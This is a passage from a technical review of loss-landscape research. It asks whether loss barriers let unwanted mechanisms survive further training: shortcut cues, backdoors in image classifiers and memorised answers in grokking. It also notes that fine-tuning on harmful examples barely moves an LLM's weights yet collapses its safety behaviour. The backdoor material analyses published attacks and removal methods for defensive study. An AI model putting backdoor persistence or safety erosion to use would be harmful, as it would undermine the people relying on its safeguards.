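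Noise in ordinary training also doesn't always get a network over a barrier. In Singh and colleagues' split runs, a barrier that formed early between two copies of a network was still there at the end of training. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* calls noise "a costly and indirect mechanism" for leaving a bad basin.

### Steps too large for a sharp minimum

Gradient descent can also climb without any noise, if its steps are large enough. Take a loss with constant curvature $h$ and its minimum at zero:

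$$L(x)=\tfrac12hx^2,\qquad x\leftarrow x-\eta hx=(1-\eta h)\,x$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. With $h=10$ and $\eta=0.15$, the factor is $-0.5$, so $x$ jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer each time. With $\eta=0.25$, the factor is $-1.5$, and each jump takes $x$ farther away. The jumps stop shrinking when $\eta$ reaches $2/h$, so gradient descent can't settle in a minimum with curvature above $2/\eta$, however high the barrier around it is.

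A real loss isn't quadratic, so the jumps need not grow forever. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, describe a "catapult", in which the loss rises, training leaves the local basin, and it eventually settles in a flatter region where the step size is stable. This is a direct exception to the premise that training doesn't climb over barriers. The limit isn't exact in practice. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier work in which the loss didn't begin to rise until the learning rate reached values as high as $40/h$, when the curvature happened to be falling.

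Instability drives training out of sharp minima, but a costly circuit may sit at a flat one. In the curve with Gao's two minima, the curvature is 2.4 at the costly minimum and 3.6 at the better one, so the learning-rate limits are 0.83 and 0.56. At a learning rate of 0.7, gradient descent can settle at the costly minimum but not at the better one.

Some evidence suggests that real networks do better than this. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) finds that large steps make networks less dependent on cues that merely happen to accompany the right answer. It also describes a possible mechanism from earlier work, in which the loss becomes steeper in the directions that represent such cues and the network ends up relying on those cues less. A costly circuit would be vulnerable in the same way if its weights lay in steep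 directions.

### Language models near the limit

Networks often train close to this limit. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2021 experiments in which full-batch gradient descent moved into ever sharper regions until the largest curvature reached about $2/\eta$. The curvature then hovered there while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. Researchers call this state the edge of stability. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that curvature rises only when it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate allows it to grow.

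Cai and colleagues looked for the same state in language models of 43 million to 787 million weights, at more than 3,000 checkpoints. The simple $2/h$ rule doesn't fit noisy batches or their training method, which rescales the step for each weight. So they replaced the loss around each checkpoint with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature, cancelled any downward curvature, and simulated further training on it at different learning rates. In a typical case, the simulation was stable at the learning rate used in training and diverged at 1.2 times that rate. Many checkpoints were this close to the edge of stability, but training with small batches stayed away from it.

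At the highest learning rate that Cai and colleagues tried, which was about ten times the stable rate, the models finished with a higher loss. So developers can't simply raise the learning rate until every unwanted minimum becomes unstable.

Cai and colleagues also found downward curvature throughout pretraining, usually less than a tenth as strong as the largest upward curvature. A local minimum has no downward curvature, so these models weren't at one. A circuit could still be protected, because the downhill direction may improve some unrelated part of the model while a barrier separates the model from every lower-loss network without the circuit.

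At the edge of stability, the weights may bounce between the walls of one steep valley for thousands of steps while drifting along its floor, so this phase doesn't show that training is changing basins either. To show that it removes costly circuits, someone would have to track a known circuit through it.

### What a falling learning rate could fix in place

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, often to a tenth of its peak or to zero. This weakens both ways of climbing over barriers. In the earlier example, cutting $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the exponent from 10.2 to 102 and the waiting time to about $3\times10^{44}$, which is too long for training to escape this way. Gradient descent can also stay in minima up to ten times sharper than before. A circuit that training might have removed at the peak rate could therefore stay permanently if it is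 still there when the rate falls.

Measurements on language models support the second half of this. Kalra and colleagues tracked a stand-in for curvature that takes little compute to measure, based on how large a step the model can take in its current direction before the loss rises. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, this measure dropped early in training, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the shorter stage that followed, as the learning rate fell. Cai and colleagues found that training left the edge of stability after the learning rate dropped. After a moderate drop, the curvature could rise enough for training to return to the edge, but after a large enough drop, training didn't return within the run.

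Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the usual learning rate schedules with one that stays constant after a short warm-up. Models trained at the constant rate ended up in flatter regions, but their loss was higher by 0.071 for a model with 1 billion weights and by 0.127 for one with 8 billion. Much of that excess presumably comes from the weights bouncing above the valley floor. The excess is larger than the barrier of 0.051 in Gao's example, but the model wouldn't necessarily clear such a barrier, because the excess is spread over a vast number of directions and a climb needs it concentrated in a few.

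A lower learning rate also slows the removal of a circuit on a shallow slope with no barrier. Cutting the rate tenfold makes that removal take ten times as long, but it multiplies the exponent in the time to cross a barrier by ten. Someone who found a persistent circuit could branch the run at several learning rates and see which pattern the removal times follow.

Lock-in may also end when the next stage of training begins. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 billion weights each, at a range of learning rates. Among models that reached the same fine-tuning loss, those trained with larger steps had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal representations had turned further from the originals. They also conclude that lowering the learning rate during pretraining makes this forgetting worse,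 because it leaves the model in a sharper region of the loss landscape. If so, lowering the rate holds a circuit in place only while the steps stay small. However, their experiments followed useful abilities, and a costly circuit might be harder to dislodge.

### Basins in random directions

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) might appear to show loss barriers directly. Chen, Wei and colleagues add increasing amounts of random noise to all the weights of a chat model until it fails. They do this for each of several tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety (refusing harmful requests). In Qwen2.5-7B, noise of 0.001 per weight left the safety score at its maximum, and noise of 0.0015 left the mathematics and knowledge scores unchanged. Coding was more fragile, with its score falling from 0.88 to 0.80 at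 0.003, to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006.

Chen and colleagues call each such region a basin. In Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, the safety basin is about as wide as the basin for basic abilities, and the coding basin is narrower. In a Mistral model of similar size, the safety basin is much narrower than the one for basic abilities. Larger models have wider basins. Qwen2.5-32B's are nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's, and the 0.5B model has hardly any.

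The flat floor comes partly from the scoring, which counts answers as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues instead scored the model by the probabilities it gave to answers, the landscape was smooth. In a small GPT-2 model, the loss on text rose from 3.05 to 3.07 with noise of 0.005 per weight, to 3.13 with 0.01 and to 3.68 with 0.02. Gradient descent works on a loss of this kind, so the flat floor is weak evidence about the slopes it would follow.

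#### How far fine-tuning moves

Chen and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the weights before and after ordinary fine-tuning, to compare it with the size of the basins. Noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights moves them a total distance of about $0.003\times\sqrt{7\times10^9}\approx251$, which they take as the radius of the basin.

| Change to the weights | Distance |
|---|---|
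| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on harmful examples | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca instructions, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| The same, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B | 26 |
| From Qwen2.5-7B to its official successor, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 |
| From Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a version distilled from DeepSeek | 359 |
| Between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

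Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, though the distilled model lies outside the radius. The first row shows why the distance the weights move is a poor predictor of which abilities are lost. Fine-tuning on harmful examples barely moved the weights, yet safety collapses quickly in that direction while the other abilities remain. Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging directions and found that a very short move along them destroyed every ability.

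#### Exits that random directions miss

A random move of length 251 spreads over 7 billion dimensions, so it typically goes only about 0.003 in any one chosen direction. The larger of the two Alpaca runs moved 3.14 in its own direction, about a thousand times further than the random moves typically go in that direction. That run may be well inside the basin by total distance and still have reached a point the random test didn't cover.

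The same thing happens at the costly saddle point in the earlier two-weight example, where the loss curves upwards by 7.4 in one direction and downwards by 0.2 in the other. The loss would rise along about nine in ten random directions from there, and the average would look like a bowl. With billions of weights, a few downhill directions would be practically impossible to find by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that directions of decreasing loss must exist in these models and that random vectors are almost at right angles to them.

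Their basins are therefore evidence that useful abilities tolerate random damage. They don't even give an upper bound on the best-path barrier around a circuit, because the tests don't include a search for a path to a better network.

Kalra and colleagues measure the pretraining basin along an actual training direction, by how large a fine-tuning step can be before it raises the pretraining loss. When they trained OLMo-2 7B further on mixtures of mathematics and general text, it scored best on school mathematics with steps beyond that limit, and kept its general knowledge best with steps below it. The model could leave the old basin without help from noise, because the fine-tuning loss was falling where the pretraining loss rose. A barrier in the pretraining loss protects a circuit during fine-tuning only if the fine-tuning loss also has a barrier there.

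## Unwanted mechanisms that survive further training

Whether a barrier protects a mechanism depends on the loss that later training minimises, which is often not the loss that produced the mechanism. Researchers have studied three kinds of unwanted mechanism that can survive further training: reliance on a misleading cue, hidden responses to a trigger, and memorised answers. To tell whether a barrier is why one of these survives, it helps to measure the slope of the loss as the mechanism weakens and how much ablating it raises the loss, and to check whether a low-loss path leads to a network without it.

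### A classifier that reads a box instead of the picture

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, added a 3×3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 photographs in a position that depended on the class, so that a box in one place might always mean an aeroplane, for example, and a box in another place a cat. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on the photographs, varying the share that had a box. The box is much easier to recognise than the object, so these networks came to depend on it. They trained other networks on the same photographs without boxes.

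To find out what a network relies on, they removed the box from the test images, moved it to a random place, or kept it and replaced the photograph with one of another class. When the box moves, a network that recognises objects stays accurate, while one that relies on the box predicts the class associated with the new position.

Lubana and colleagues then looked for paths between a ResNet-18 that uses boxes and one that ignores them. With the method of Garipov and colleagues, they easily found curved paths along which the network kept performing well. The straight path had a barrier, even after they reordered the hidden units to match. Networks along the curve differ in how they respond to a moved box, so the curve does lead from one mechanism to the other. This is close to the direct test that experiments with ordinary pairs of networks couldn't provide, and the result contradicts the adaptation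 premise.

#### Why ordinary fine-tuning keeps the cue

Networks often still rely on the cue after further training. Lubana and colleagues took networks that relied on a box in the image and fine-tuned them for 100 passes through images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the networks responded to altered images much as before, and there was no loss barrier on the straight line between the old and new weights. At a large learning rate, there was a barrier on that line, and the new network no longer relied on the box.

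Large steps might have carried the network over a loss barrier, or they might have moved it further across a flat region of the loss. One result favours the second explanation. When every training image had a box, the network learned nothing useful about the objects, and fine-tuning then changed its response to boxes even at a small learning rate. A barrier should stop small steps in particular. But this network started fine-tuning with a high loss on box-free images, so the gradient was steep and most of the network had to change.

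Box-free images put much less pressure on a network that already recognises objects fairly well. The circuit that detects boxes has none to detect, so weakening it barely changes the loss. On the original training images the circuit is useful, because a box always indicates the right answer when present. The circuit therefore doesn't raise the loss on either set of images. It would raise the loss on images with misplaced boxes, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't include any.

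#### Fine-tuning that creates a barrier on purpose

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks with a barrier between them on every straight line, even after alignment, must rely on different mechanisms. They prove this for a simplified case with one hidden layer. The conjecture suggested a way to change a mechanism, which is to move the network until a barrier separates it from its old weights. Their connectivity-based fine-tuning minimises

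$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_t\Big|1-L_{\text{box}}\big((1-t)\theta+t\theta_C\big)\Big|+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\bar r_k^{\,\text{box}}-\bar r_k^{\,\text{clean}}\big\|^2$$

where $\theta_C$ is the box-reading network. The first term is the usual loss on a small set of box-free images. The second picks a point on the straight line back to the old network, usually near the middle, and pushes the loss on boxed images there towards 1. The third compares the network's average internal representation $\bar r_k$ of each of the $K$ classes with and without boxes, and penalises any difference.

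The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks first trained on images, 70% of which had a box. Each method could then use 2,500 box-free images. In the last column, the correct answer is the one the box indicates, so a network that ignores boxes should score about 10%.

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Box in random place | Correct box, random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
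| Ordinary, learning rate 0.01 | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.001 | 74.9 | 98.8 | 16.3 | 91.1 |
| Last layer only | 70.9 | 95.8 | 29.9 | 65.8 |
| Connectivity-based | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| The same without the barrier term | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| The same without the representation term | 72.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 8.3 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still followed the box when the box and the picture disagreed. Connectivity-based fine-tuning nearly eliminated this, and accuracy on box-free images was only 2.6 points lower. A new network trained on the same 2,500 images reached just 47.5%, so connectivity-based fine-tuning also kept most of what the original network had learned about objects.

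In this method, the two ends of the line coincide at the start of fine-tuning, so there is no barrier between them. A barrier forms between the network and its starting point only as the network moves away, so the network never had to get past it. The barrier term also puts the boxed images into the loss and rewards a change in how the network handles them, which box-free images can't do.

On CIFAR-10, the representation term does much of this by itself, since accuracy with a misplaced box was still 72.1% without the barrier term. On CIFAR-100, where both the colour and position of the box depend on the class, the representation term alone barely reduced the network's reliance on the box. The network followed the box on 88.9% of random pictures, compared with 89.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the barrier term reduced this to 21.2%. With 25 box-free images per class, the class averages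 may be too imprecise for the representation term to have much effect, but a real barrier in that combined loss would produce the same result.

The barrier term can also overshoot, making the network avoid the answer that a cue indicates. In a third dataset, each photograph was joined to a clothing picture that served as the cue. Without the representation term, accuracy with the correct cue fell to between 20% and 40%, far below accuracy without that cue. The network's mechanism differed from the original network's, but it still depended on the cue.

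Lubana and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning must cross a loss barrier when the desired mechanism is much more complex than the cue. Their curved paths are evidence against this explanation, at least for the CIFAR-10 results. The evidence there suggests that the fine-tuning loss does not depend on the cue.

### Backdoors and clean data

A backdoor is a network's hidden response to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The network behaves normally on clean images but gives an answer the attacker chose when the trigger is present. It learns this from altered examples in its training data. Someone who later receives the network usually has some clean images but doesn't know the trigger.

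Suppose a single ReLU unit detects the backdoor's trigger and is off on every clean image. It gets no gradient from clean images, and ablating it doesn't change the loss on them. On the altered training data, the backdoor lowers the loss. If 10% of the images have the trigger, and a network without the backdoor gives the attacker's answer a probability of 0.001, each triggered image has a loss of 6.9, and together they add 0.69 to the average loss. The backdoor therefore isn't a globally costly circuit on either the clean or the altered data.

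In real networks the backdoor shares units with useful computations, so fine-tuning on clean data can disturb it by accident. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) compared removal methods on CIFAR-10 networks, using a set of clean images 5% the size of the training set. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's answer for five published attacks, each with a different trigger.

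| Attack | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After moving away from the old weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 96.1% | 0.2% |
| WaNet | 89.7% | 17.1% | 0.04% |
| Low Frequency | 99.3% | 78.4% | 1.3% |
| Input-aware | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed some backdoors almost completely and left others nearly intact. A loss barrier could explain why those backdoors remained, but it could also be that fine-tuning put little pressure on the model to remove them.

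#### A straight way out

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored network on all the available clean images so that a shortage of data would not affect the result. They then measured the losses along the straight line from the backdoored network to the fine-tuned one, and for the same distance beyond it. Between the two networks, the clean loss fell steadily. The backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger works, stayed low for three of the four attacks. A little beyond the fine-tuned network, the backdoor loss rose sharply while the clean loss hardly changed.

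This is unusually direct evidence against a barrier. The clean loss first falls and then stays nearly level along the straight line from the original network to one in which the trigger mostly fails. Fine-tuning stops before the trigger fails because the clean loss has flattened out.

They explain the rise by assuming that the backdoored network sits at a minimum of the backdoor loss. If $H$ is the curvature of that loss and $d$ the step from the old weights to the fine-tuned ones, moving $t$ times as far changes the backdoor loss by about

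$$\frac{t^2}{2}\,d^\top H\,d$$

A defender minimises the clean loss, so a basin in the backdoor loss doesn't hold training in place, though Wei and colleagues describe fine-tuning as trapped in a region of low backdoor loss. The basin even helps with removal, because moving far enough in any curved direction weakens the backdoor. Doubling the distance quadruples the rise in backdoor loss.

Their removal method makes use of this by minimising

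$$-\,\|\theta_s-\theta_{s,0}\|+10\,\max\big(0,\;L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)-0.1\big)$$

Here $\theta_s$ denotes the weights of the network's linear layers and $\theta_{s,0}$ their original values. The method moves the weights as far as possible from $\theta_{s,0}$ and adds a penalty only if the clean loss exceeds 0.1. It also keeps their overall size fixed, because scaling them could otherwise increase the distance without changing the network's answers. For the five attacks in the table, clean accuracy ended within one percentage point of its level after ordinary fine-tuning.

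Removing the trigger's effect slightly lowers accuracy on clean images. When Wei and colleagues raised the factor from 10 to 40, average clean accuracy over three attacks rose from 92.1% to 92.5%, but the trigger's average success rate also rose, from 0.3% to 9.4%. Training on the clean images therefore seems to pull the network slightly towards its old weights. This pull is too weak to suggest a barrier, and it may just reflect the benefit of staying close to well-trained weights when there are few images to learn from.

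#### Curves between two backdoored networks

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, removed backdoors by taking two networks with the same backdoor and training a curve between their weights on clean images only. Training can move the middle of the curve, and keeping the backdoor there doesn't lower the loss on clean images.

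The backdoor disappeared close to the ends of the curve. A network one tenth of the way along takes 81% of its weights from the nearer end, 18% from the adjustable middle point and 1% from the far end. Moving this far along the curve reduced the trigger's success from nearly 100% to 1.1% for a VGG network on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 clean images. Clean accuracy was 88%, compared with 85% and 87% at the ends. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images reduced the trigger's success to 1.5%, but clean accuracy was 84%.

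The difference was larger for a ResNet that reads house numbers. With 250 clean images, the curve and ordinary fine-tuning both gave a clean accuracy of 89%, but the trigger still worked 63% of the time after fine-tuning and 4.3% of the time on the curve. Two networks with equal clean accuracy can therefore differ greatly in whether they keep the backdoor, as one would expect if the loss on clean data doesn't depend on it. Adding random noise to the VGG network's weights cut clean accuracy to 21% and left the trigger working 97% of the time. This is another sign that random directions miss low-loss routes away from the backdoor that a search can find.

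Zhao and colleagues found their barrier in a different experiment. They used a curve to connect an ordinary network to one trained to withstand adversarial inputs, which are images with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes. Along the curve, the loss on adversarial images had a barrier, but the loss on ordinary images did not. This result isn't evidence about whether a barrier protects a backdoor.

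#### What the reported barriers measure

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, report large barriers between backdoored networks and cleaned ones. They measured the backdoor error, the share of trigger images that don't produce the attacker's answer, along the straight line between the two. It is close to 0% in the backdoored network and close to 100% in the cleaned one, so it has to rise somewhere. They conclude that the networks lie in different basins. That is true for the backdoor error, but the clean loss could be level along the whole line.

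| Study | Path | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Straight line past the fine-tuned network | Clean loss | Falls, then stays nearly level |
| Wei and colleagues | The same line | Backdoor loss | Stays low for most attacks, then rises |
| Zhao and colleagues | Curve between two backdoored networks | Clean error | Similar to the ends a tenth of the way in |
| Zhao and colleagues | Curve from an ordinary to an adversarially trained network | Loss on adversarial images | Barrier |
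| Min and colleagues | Straight line from a backdoored to a cleaned network | Backdoor error | Rises |

For comparison, Min and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on images that contained the real trigger but had the correct labels, so the backdoor raised the loss. For ResNet-18, with triggers on 5% of the original training images, the trigger's average success rate over four attacks fell from 99.1% to 1.3%, and clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Even a small weakening of the backdoor lowers this loss, so ordinary gradient steps remove it.

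A defender doesn't normally have the real trigger, so the practical method uses a reconstruction. Each step computes the gradient at a point partway back towards the backdoored network, using clean images and images with the reconstructed trigger, then applies that gradient to the current network. The backdoor is stronger at the earlier point, so the gradient against it is larger. On the same ResNet-18 networks, this method reduced the trigger's average success rate to 2.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%.

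#### Slow erosion

Even clean data can remove a backdoor if training goes on long enough. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) repeatedly fine-tuned networks on clean images that changed slightly each time. They rotated handwritten digits by a further four degrees at every update and shifted the hue of CIFAR-10 photographs. The backdoors worked at least 99% of the time at first but faded over the updates, and faded faster with larger learning rates.

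The changing images probably matter because they keep the clean loss from settling. Without any updates, accuracy on the digits would have fallen from 99% to 46% after 15 rounds of rotation. The network therefore has to keep adjusting, which gradually weakens a backdoor that shares weights with useful computations. The updates also included weight decay, which may have helped remove the backdoor.

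Li and colleagues prove that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor, but they assume a strongly convex loss. Such a loss has one minimum and no barriers, so the theorem can't show that real networks have no barriers. Under the same assumption, they estimate how many fine-tuning steps removal takes. If the clean and backdoor losses have the same curvature, doubling the share of altered training images doubles that estimate.

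For these image classifiers, the evidence suggests that a backdoor survives because it doesn't affect the clean loss and because further training removes it only slowly and by accident. Nothing in the studies suggests that a barrier in the clean loss keeps it in place.

### Memorised answers in grokking

Cues and backdoors persist because later training data barely test them. In grokking, by contrast, the network keeps training on the same examples and eventually replaces its memorised answers without outside intervention. A standard task is addition modulo 97, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 97. The network trains on about half of the 9,409 possible pairs. It soon answers all of these correctly, but may take thousands more steps to do well on the rest.

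Training can continue to change the network during this period because the loss can still fall after accuracy reaches 100%. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.010 to 0.001. Weight decay also continues to pull the weights toward zero. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes one explanation in its survey of the field, which is that memorising circuits form quickly but need large weights, while a general circuit forms slowly and can do the same work with smaller ones.

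A simple model shows how one circuit could replace the other without a barrier. Suppose that on the training examples both circuits can produce the same correct output, but the memorising circuit needs weights with a total squared size of 200 and the general one needs 100. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying both layers' weights by $u$ multiplies the output by $u^2$. If the general circuit supplies a share $u^2$ of the output and the memorising circuit supplies the rest, the output doesn't change and the penalty on weight size is

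$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\big[200(1-u^2)+100u^2\big]=\lambda\,(100-50u^2)$$

The penalty falls all the way from $u=0$ to $u=1$. Ablating the memorising circuit at the start would ruin the network's answers, but shrinking it while the general circuit grows never raises the total loss.

But the slope at $u=0$ is zero, so the exchange starts very slowly. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda=1$, the general circuit's share takes about 4,600 steps to grow from one millionth to 1%, and about another 2,600 to reach half. Accuracy on new examples would hardly change for most of that time. The model starts with a tiny general circuit already in place, whereas real training must also create one.

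#### Almost no movement

Chan and colleagues measured how far a one-layer transformer's weights move as it learns to compute $x^2+y$ modulo 67. The average net movement per layer over 20 passes through the data fell from about 1 at the start of training to about 0.01 after 100 passes and about 0.0001 by the end. They also copied the network at different times and added tiny random noise to each copy. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 passes stayed almost identical for a long time, so small disturbances didn't send them towards different solutions.

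Chan and colleagues compare this to glass, whose atoms move too slowly to reach a more stable arrangement. The earlier comparison to metal grains also involves slow atoms, but there an energy barrier slows them. Chan and colleagues instead blame weak gradients after the training loss drops rapidly. They cite earlier work by Zhang and others in which the training loss fell steadily during the change from memorising to generalising, and the number of available solutions didn't collapse.

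If the training loss does fall steadily, there is no need to search for a low path. The training run is a path from the memorising network to the general one, and the highest rise in loss along it is an upper bound on the best-path barrier.

Their intervention is less conclusive. Whenever the weights started to move in an almost straight line, they swapped randomly chosen weights within a layer. In the best setting, they swapped 1% at a time. Networks then reached 99% test accuracy after about 650 passes instead of about 3,000. Large random noise had a similar effect. These disturbances may have helped networks cross nearly flat regions of the loss, or they may have carried them over a barrier. The swapping rule allowed the loss to rise as high as it had been before training, so a network could have crossed a large barrier.

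A much simpler model shows that a long delay doesn't require a barrier. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2025) studies logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. In its simplified task, every example has the same label and the inputs are random noise. The classifier's output is $S\cdot x+b$. It can fit the examples by adjusting $S$ to the noise, or ignore the input by making the offset $b$ dominate.

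Whether the classifier learns the general rule depends on the ratio of input dimensions to training examples. Below one half, it eventually learns the rule, but the delay grows without limit as the ratio approaches one half. In the experiments, which used 40,000 examples, the threshold is 20,000 dimensions. Above this threshold, the classifier continues to rely on the noise however long training lasts. The loss is convex, so there can be no loss barrier at any ratio. Just below the threshold, the slope towards the general rule is almost zero, and this alone can produce an arbitrarily long delay, without weight decay or random batches.

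#### Where the training and validation regions overlap

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, look for the cause of grokking in the data. The weight settings that do well on the training examples form one region, and those that do well on the validation examples form another. If the regions coincide, a network that learns the training examples also does well on the validation examples. If they only partly overlap, the weights can enter the training region long before they reach the overlap.

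The main experiment changed only how examples were split between the training and validation sets. It always put $a+b$ and $b+a$, which have the same answer, in the same set, so the training set was as large as before but contained fewer independent facts. Validation accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions. Grokking gradually returned as the share of matching pairs kept together fell from 100% towards 70%.

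The experiment also weakens one version of the barrier explanation, in which the sudden spikes in training loss common in grokking runs carry the network over the barrier. Tian and colleagues found similar spikes in the runs that never generalised, so spikes alone are not enough to make a network generalise.

They also claim that no choice of learning rate or weight decay can produce grokking once the regions align. To test this, they trained networks on a harder task with increasing amounts of data. Runs that only memorised became rarer and then disappeared, while runs that learned both sets together became more common. But no run showed grokking, even with the least data, so the results support the claim about alignment better than the claim about what causes grokking.

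Misaligned regions and weak gradients are compatible explanations. The first concerns where the general solutions are, and the second how quickly a network gets there. Tian and colleagues say that the delay also depends on the route training takes. They found a path between two independently trained networks along which the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%. This supports the idea of a connected low-loss region, but it is relevant to the delay only if one end of such a path is a network that still memorises.

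#### Brief changes in weight decay

Lin and Wang tested the idea of slow drift by raising or lowering weight decay for 500 passes and then restoring it. They did this at thousands of points across 70 training runs, always while accuracy on new examples was still no better than guessing. Early in this period, the size of the change had no consistent effect on when the network generalised. Later in the period, larger increases in weight decay made the network generalise sooner, and larger decreases delayed it longer.

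Near the end of the waiting period, the shift in timing was roughly proportional to the change in weight decay, which fits a network moving steadily down a gentle slope. Escape from behind a barrier should be much more sensitive to the force on the network, because the waiting time depends exponentially on the barrier's height. But the response to a small change could look proportional in either case, so this result isn't conclusive.

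Lin and Wang used the whole training set at every step, and Chan and colleagues also trained without random batches, yet both teams still saw delayed generalisation. This is a stronger reason to doubt noise-driven escape, because noise can't have carried the network over a barrier in runs without noise. It is also the clearest conflict with Ersoy and Wiesner, who attribute grokking to such escapes. Their experiment shows that a barrier can cause a delay in networks placed behind one, but the other studies show that generalisation can be delayed without a barrier.

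The evidence mostly favours slow removal over a barrier in networks that eventually generalise, but it is less clear what happens in those that don't. Of the first 1,000 networks that Lin and Wang trained to judge whether two numbers are both odd or both even, only 177 reached 95% accuracy on new examples within 10,000 passes. The other 823 may have needed more time, or their training data may not have favoured the general rule strongly enough. Some could also have been at a local minimum. Distinguishing these explanations would require longer runs or a search for low-loss paths from those networks.
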